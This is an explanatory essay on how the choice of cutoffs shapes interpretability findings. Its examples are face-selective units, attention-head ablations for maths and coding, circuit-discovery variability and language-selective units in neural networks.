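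Selecting a fixed number of components, such as five heads, has the same effect, except that the selected share shrinks as models grow. Some methods combine cutoffs. For example, Li and Subramani's circuits contained units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

### Face-selective units

Researchers who look for specialized units in networks have borrowed several criteria from neuroscience. One established rule counts a unit as face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Researchers usually express this with an index:

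(response to faces − response to other images) / (response to faces + response to other images)

A response twice as strong gives an index of 1/3, which researchers often round to 0.3. An index of exactly 0.3 corresponds to a response 1.86 times as strong.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared this rule with three others in an image network trained to recognize both faces and objects. The others were two significance tests and a cutoff of 0.65 on d′, which divides the difference between average responses by their spread. The index marked up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while the other three criteria each marked at most 3%.

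The order changed when Lado and Dobs analysed kernels, which are groups of units that apply the same filter at different positions in an image. d′ classified the most kernels as face-selective, up to 35%, and was the only measure by which face selectivity clearly increased in deeper layers. Conclusions about how much of the network specializes in faces, and whether specialization grows with depth, would therefore depend on the criterion.

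A third conclusion did not depend on the choice of criterion. Lado and Dobs selected 96 kernels with each of the four criteria and trained classifiers to identify 100 people from the kernels' activations. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets, even though the criteria classed different numbers of components as selective.

These results do not favour significance tests over ratios in general. When Lado and Dobs ranked kernels by how much damage their removal caused, the index matched that ranking better than the other three measures did. But its correlation with the ranking had a magnitude of only 0.29, so none of the four was a good substitute for ablation.

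The index has another problem if responses can be negative. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) studied a version that compares a unit's average response to one class of image with its average response to all others. This index is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but in AlexNet, an image classifier, it could exceed 1 because some units had negative average responses to the other classes.

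For example, a unit with average responses of 3 and −1 has an index of 4/2, or 2. If the second average is −2.9, the index is 5.9/0.1, or 59, and if it is −3.1, the index is −61. A cutoff of 0.5 would accept a unit with an index of 59 and reject one with an index of −61, although their responses are almost the same.

High values can mislead even when the index stays within its range. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles, which means its response to them was almost ten times its average response to other images. It also scored 0.808 for chainsaws, so it would count as selective for both classes under a cutoff of 0.8. Yet the most common class among the 100 images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, with 14 images.

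Gale and colleagues also examined a rule from earlier research under which a unit counts as an object detector if more than 75% of the images that activate it most strongly show the same class. One AlexNet unit passed because 95 of its top 100 images showed monarch butterflies, and it would also pass a 90% cutoff. But the unit did not respond at all to 72 other butterfly images that the network classified correctly, and its most common response to butterflies was zero. The score depends only on the strongest responses, so no cutoff on it can show how many butterflies the unit misses.

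### Five heads for mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that language models depend on small sets of attention heads for abilities such as mathematics and coding. Its main experiments ablate the top five heads for each ability. The paper gives two reasons for choosing five: ablating more heads adds progressively less damage, and usually fewer than five heads matter, which leaves room for errors in the search.

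An appendix gives results for one to five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for maths word problems and general benchmarks.

| Heads ablated | Drop in maths score (points) | Drop in general score (points) | Ratio | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 0.0 | undefined | 28.1 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 0.1 | 307 | 30.6 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 0.4 | 85 | 33.4 |
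| 4 | 39.6 | 0.5 | 79 | 39.1 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 1.1 | 44 | 47.3 |

The claim that a few heads matter greatly for maths does not depend on choosing five heads as the cutoff. A single head accounts for more than half of the damage, while ablating five random heads lowered the maths score by only 6 points on average. But a claim about how specific the heads are to maths would depend heavily on the cutoff if it used the ratio. Between two and five heads, the ratio falls from 307 to 44, while the difference score rises from 31 to 47 points. The ratio falls mostly because its denominator, the small drop in the general score, grows from 0.1 to 1.1 points.

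The table does not support the first reason for stopping at five. After the first head, each additional one adds more damage than the one before (2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points), so any levelling off must begin after the fifth.

The cutoff matters more for coding. Ablating one head lowered the coding score by 1.4 points, while ablating five lowered it by 16.0, so a study of single heads would have found little sign of localization. For swearing, though, ablating one head cut the model's output of swear words by 82%. Fixing the number at five did not guarantee a positive result, since ablating five heads chosen for hazardous knowledge of biology lowered the score on that test by only 0.5 points.

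The combined effect of the five heads is more certain than the claim that each of them is a maths head. To check their faster method, the researchers also ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time to find those that mattered most for maths. The faster method found, on average, a third of the top five heads from this search with 100 evaluations of the model, and just over half with 300. According to the paper, only two heads account for most of the damage, so the remaining places on the list go to heads with small effects that noise can easily reorder.

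Ablating a fixed number of heads also complicates the paper's conclusion that larger models localize abilities more strongly. Five heads are about 1% of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.5% of those in the 8B model. Ablating them lowered the maths score by 22.8 points in the smaller model and 40.6 in the larger one, which fits the conclusion. But the smaller model scored only 32.9% before ablation, so it lost 69% of its correct answers, compared with 52% for the larger model. For maths in these two models, the conclusion depends on whether the researcher measures damage in points or as a share of the original score.

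### Circuits of ten connections or ten thousand

Methods that find circuits usually keep the connections whose importance, averaged over many prompts, passes a cutoff. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate with sampling error. For three tasks in three language models, they repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They also reworded the prompts and changed settings such as the averaging method.

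Small changes often produced very different circuits. One reason is that even the exact effect of a connection varies widely between prompts. Fast approximations add more error. Méloux and colleagues also point out that selecting connections can turn small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit.

Suppose 200 connections are candidates for a circuit. 150 have average effects far above the cutoff and always pass, while the other 50 are so close to it that each passes in half of the samples, independently of the others. Two circuits found from different samples will share about 87% of the connections that appear in either. If only 20 connections are far above the cutoff and 180 are close to it, the overlap falls to about 42%. The overlap can differ this much even when the effects are estimated equally precisely in both cases, because it depends on how many connections are near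 the cutoff.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such changes affect the conclusion a researcher would report. Mahale tested GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, combining different settings for seven choices, including the search method, the replacement activations, the score for judging circuits and the cutoff. All the settings came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment. A program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how widely it was distributed.

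A circuit met the cutoff in 7,561 of 15,840 combinations. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the results, was that the behaviour was located mainly in early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that the same behaviour was located mainly in late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

| What the analyses have in common | How often two analyses disagree |
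|---|---|
| Model and task only | 73.2% |
| The same cutoff | 70.7% |
| The same score for judging circuits | 59.4% |
| The same circuit size | 27.5% |
| The same circuit size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a cutoff hardly helps, because the size of a circuit depends as much on the analysis as on the model. The same cutoff selects circuits of very different sizes when researchers apply it to different scores or use different ablations. Circuits could contain from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A third had the minimum and 27% had the maximum.

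The cutoff also determined which analyses produced any result. Almost every combination produced one when Mahale scored circuits by the damage from removing them, but 78% produced none when the score was how well a circuit worked alone. The 73.2% figure covers only the combinations that produced a result, so the removal score is heavily overrepresented in it.

Comparing circuits of the same size removes most of the disagreement, but part of the improvement is trivial. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same localization claim, as did random circuits of that size, because circuits this large included connections from every part of the model. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the methods found the same mechanism.

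The methods found more than noise, since their circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size. But after correcting for chance, different circuits' agreement on which prompts they answered correctly was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. They are therefore unlikely to be versions of one mechanism, which is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explained the varied circuits in their study. Mahale tested only one small model on one task, so the rates of disagreement may be quite different for other models and tasks.

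### Conclusions that held when the cutoff moved

Other researchers have varied their cutoffs and reached the same conclusion each time. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied how language models work out a task from examples in the prompt. They divided this into two steps, first recognizing which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and then learning which one fits each text. They scored every attention head for its contribution to each step and used the top 3% in their main experiments, about 30 heads in Llama3-8B.

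To tell the two steps apart, they measured both accuracy and how often the model gave any of the possible answers, right or wrong. Ablating the heads for the first step reduced how often the model gave a possible answer from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell. Ablating the heads for the second step lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the model still usually chose one of the possible answers.

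Yang and colleagues then repeated the ablations at each whole-percentage cutoff from 1% to 10%. The contrast between the two kinds of head remained at every cutoff. This is good evidence that the distinction does not depend on the 3% cutoff, but it does not show that 3% of heads perform each step. In another experiment, they added the outputs of the first kind of head to a prompt without examples. Accuracy kept improving as they included more heads, up to about 7%, so the 3% cutoff left out some heads that helped.

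Yang and colleagues' comparison of different rankings also shows why a cutoff needs a matching baseline. If two random sets each contain 3% of the heads, about 1.5% of the heads that appear in at least one set are expected to appear in both. If each set contains 10% of the heads, the expected overlap is 5.3%. An overlap well above chance at the 3% cutoff could therefore be no better than chance at 10%, so Yang and colleagues compare their overlap with the value for random sets.

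Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, propose that examples help a model partly because some heads remove information irrelevant to the task. For each head, they measured how ablation changed the share of variation in the model's activations that was relevant to the task. For their main ablations, they classed a head as a "denoising head" if removing it lowered this share by more than 5%.

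The denoising heads mattered most when the right answer did not appear among the examples, so the model could not copy it. When Cho and colleagues ablated these heads in Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy on such prompts fell from 14.5% to 1.1%. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.7%. On a set of film reviews, every cutoff they tried, from near 0 to 20%, separated the denoising heads from random ones.

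This addresses the concern that 5% was a lucky choice, though only for one model and one dataset. The intact model scored below 1% on two of the six datasets in the average, so the ablation could remove almost nothing there. The effect was weaker in another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where accuracy fell from 48.7% to 37.5% after ablating the heads selected with the 5% cutoff and to 46.3% after ablating random heads. Cho and colleagues searched only half of that model's layers, so they may have missed some denoising heads.

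A claim about language also held when the cutoff changed. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, ranked units by how reliably each responded more to the sentences, and called the top 1% language-selective. Using the same percentage in every model makes the models easier to compare.

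They ablated the top 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125% of units in ten models. Ablating even the smallest set lowered performance on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. That set would be about 164 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The conclusion that a small set of these units is important for language therefore does not depend on the 1% cutoff.

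That result does not show that the units are specific to language. They responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that ablating them leaves a model unable to understand its input, and so unable to do any task presented in words. In the brain, by contrast, damage to language areas can leave arithmetic and other reasoning largely intact. The ranking identifies units that respond selectively, but it cannot show, at any cutoff, that ablating them impairs only language.

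Another result in the same paper did depend on the number of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues used units from the models to predict activity in the human language areas. Language-selective units predicted it better than random units when the sets were small, but the advantage was not statistically significant at every size they tested. A study that used only the largest sets could have missed the advantage.

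### Cutoffs that remain untested

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support demanding reasoning and theory of mind, but here they ablated only the top 1%. They found evidence of specialized units for reasoning in three of ten models and for theory of mind in four. They list the single cutoff as a limitation, because specialized units might make up more or less than 1% of the total. It is unknown whether the differences between models would remain at other cutoffs.

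The search for theory-of-mind units selected a fixed share of units, a method that returns a set even when no unit is specialized. It compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. If no unit in a model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would still have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, and the method would select them. If the selected units have no effect, the model may have no specialized units, or the noisy ranking may have missed them. Repeating the selection with new stories or trying several cutoffs would help to distinguish these explanations.

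The study of maths and coding heads also relied on a boundary that nobody appears to have varied. Its search sometimes returned "universal heads", which affected several abilities, and the researchers removed these from the lists of task-specific heads. They describe universal heads as ones found consistently across different tasks, but give no numerical rule for excluding them.

Removing universal heads makes sense when looking for specialized ones, but it also lowers the off-task damage that the paper then reports as evidence of specialization. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the paper classed one head as universal because ablating it lowered the coding score by 44.5 points and the maths score by 19.7. The general score fell by 1.9 points, less than the 2.2 points lost after ablating the five heads chosen for coding. If the researchers had compared coding only with general performance, the excluded head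 would have looked more specific to coding than the five they kept.

A ratio cutoff would not have adequately replaced their judgement. Ablating one universal head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average maths score by 81.3 points and the general score by 37.9. The ratio is 2.1, so the head would pass a cutoff of 2 as specific to maths. But the general score could hardly have fallen further, because the ablation left the model close to guessing on all four general benchmarks, with scores of about 23% to 30% on the multiple-choice tests and 59% on yes-or-no questions.
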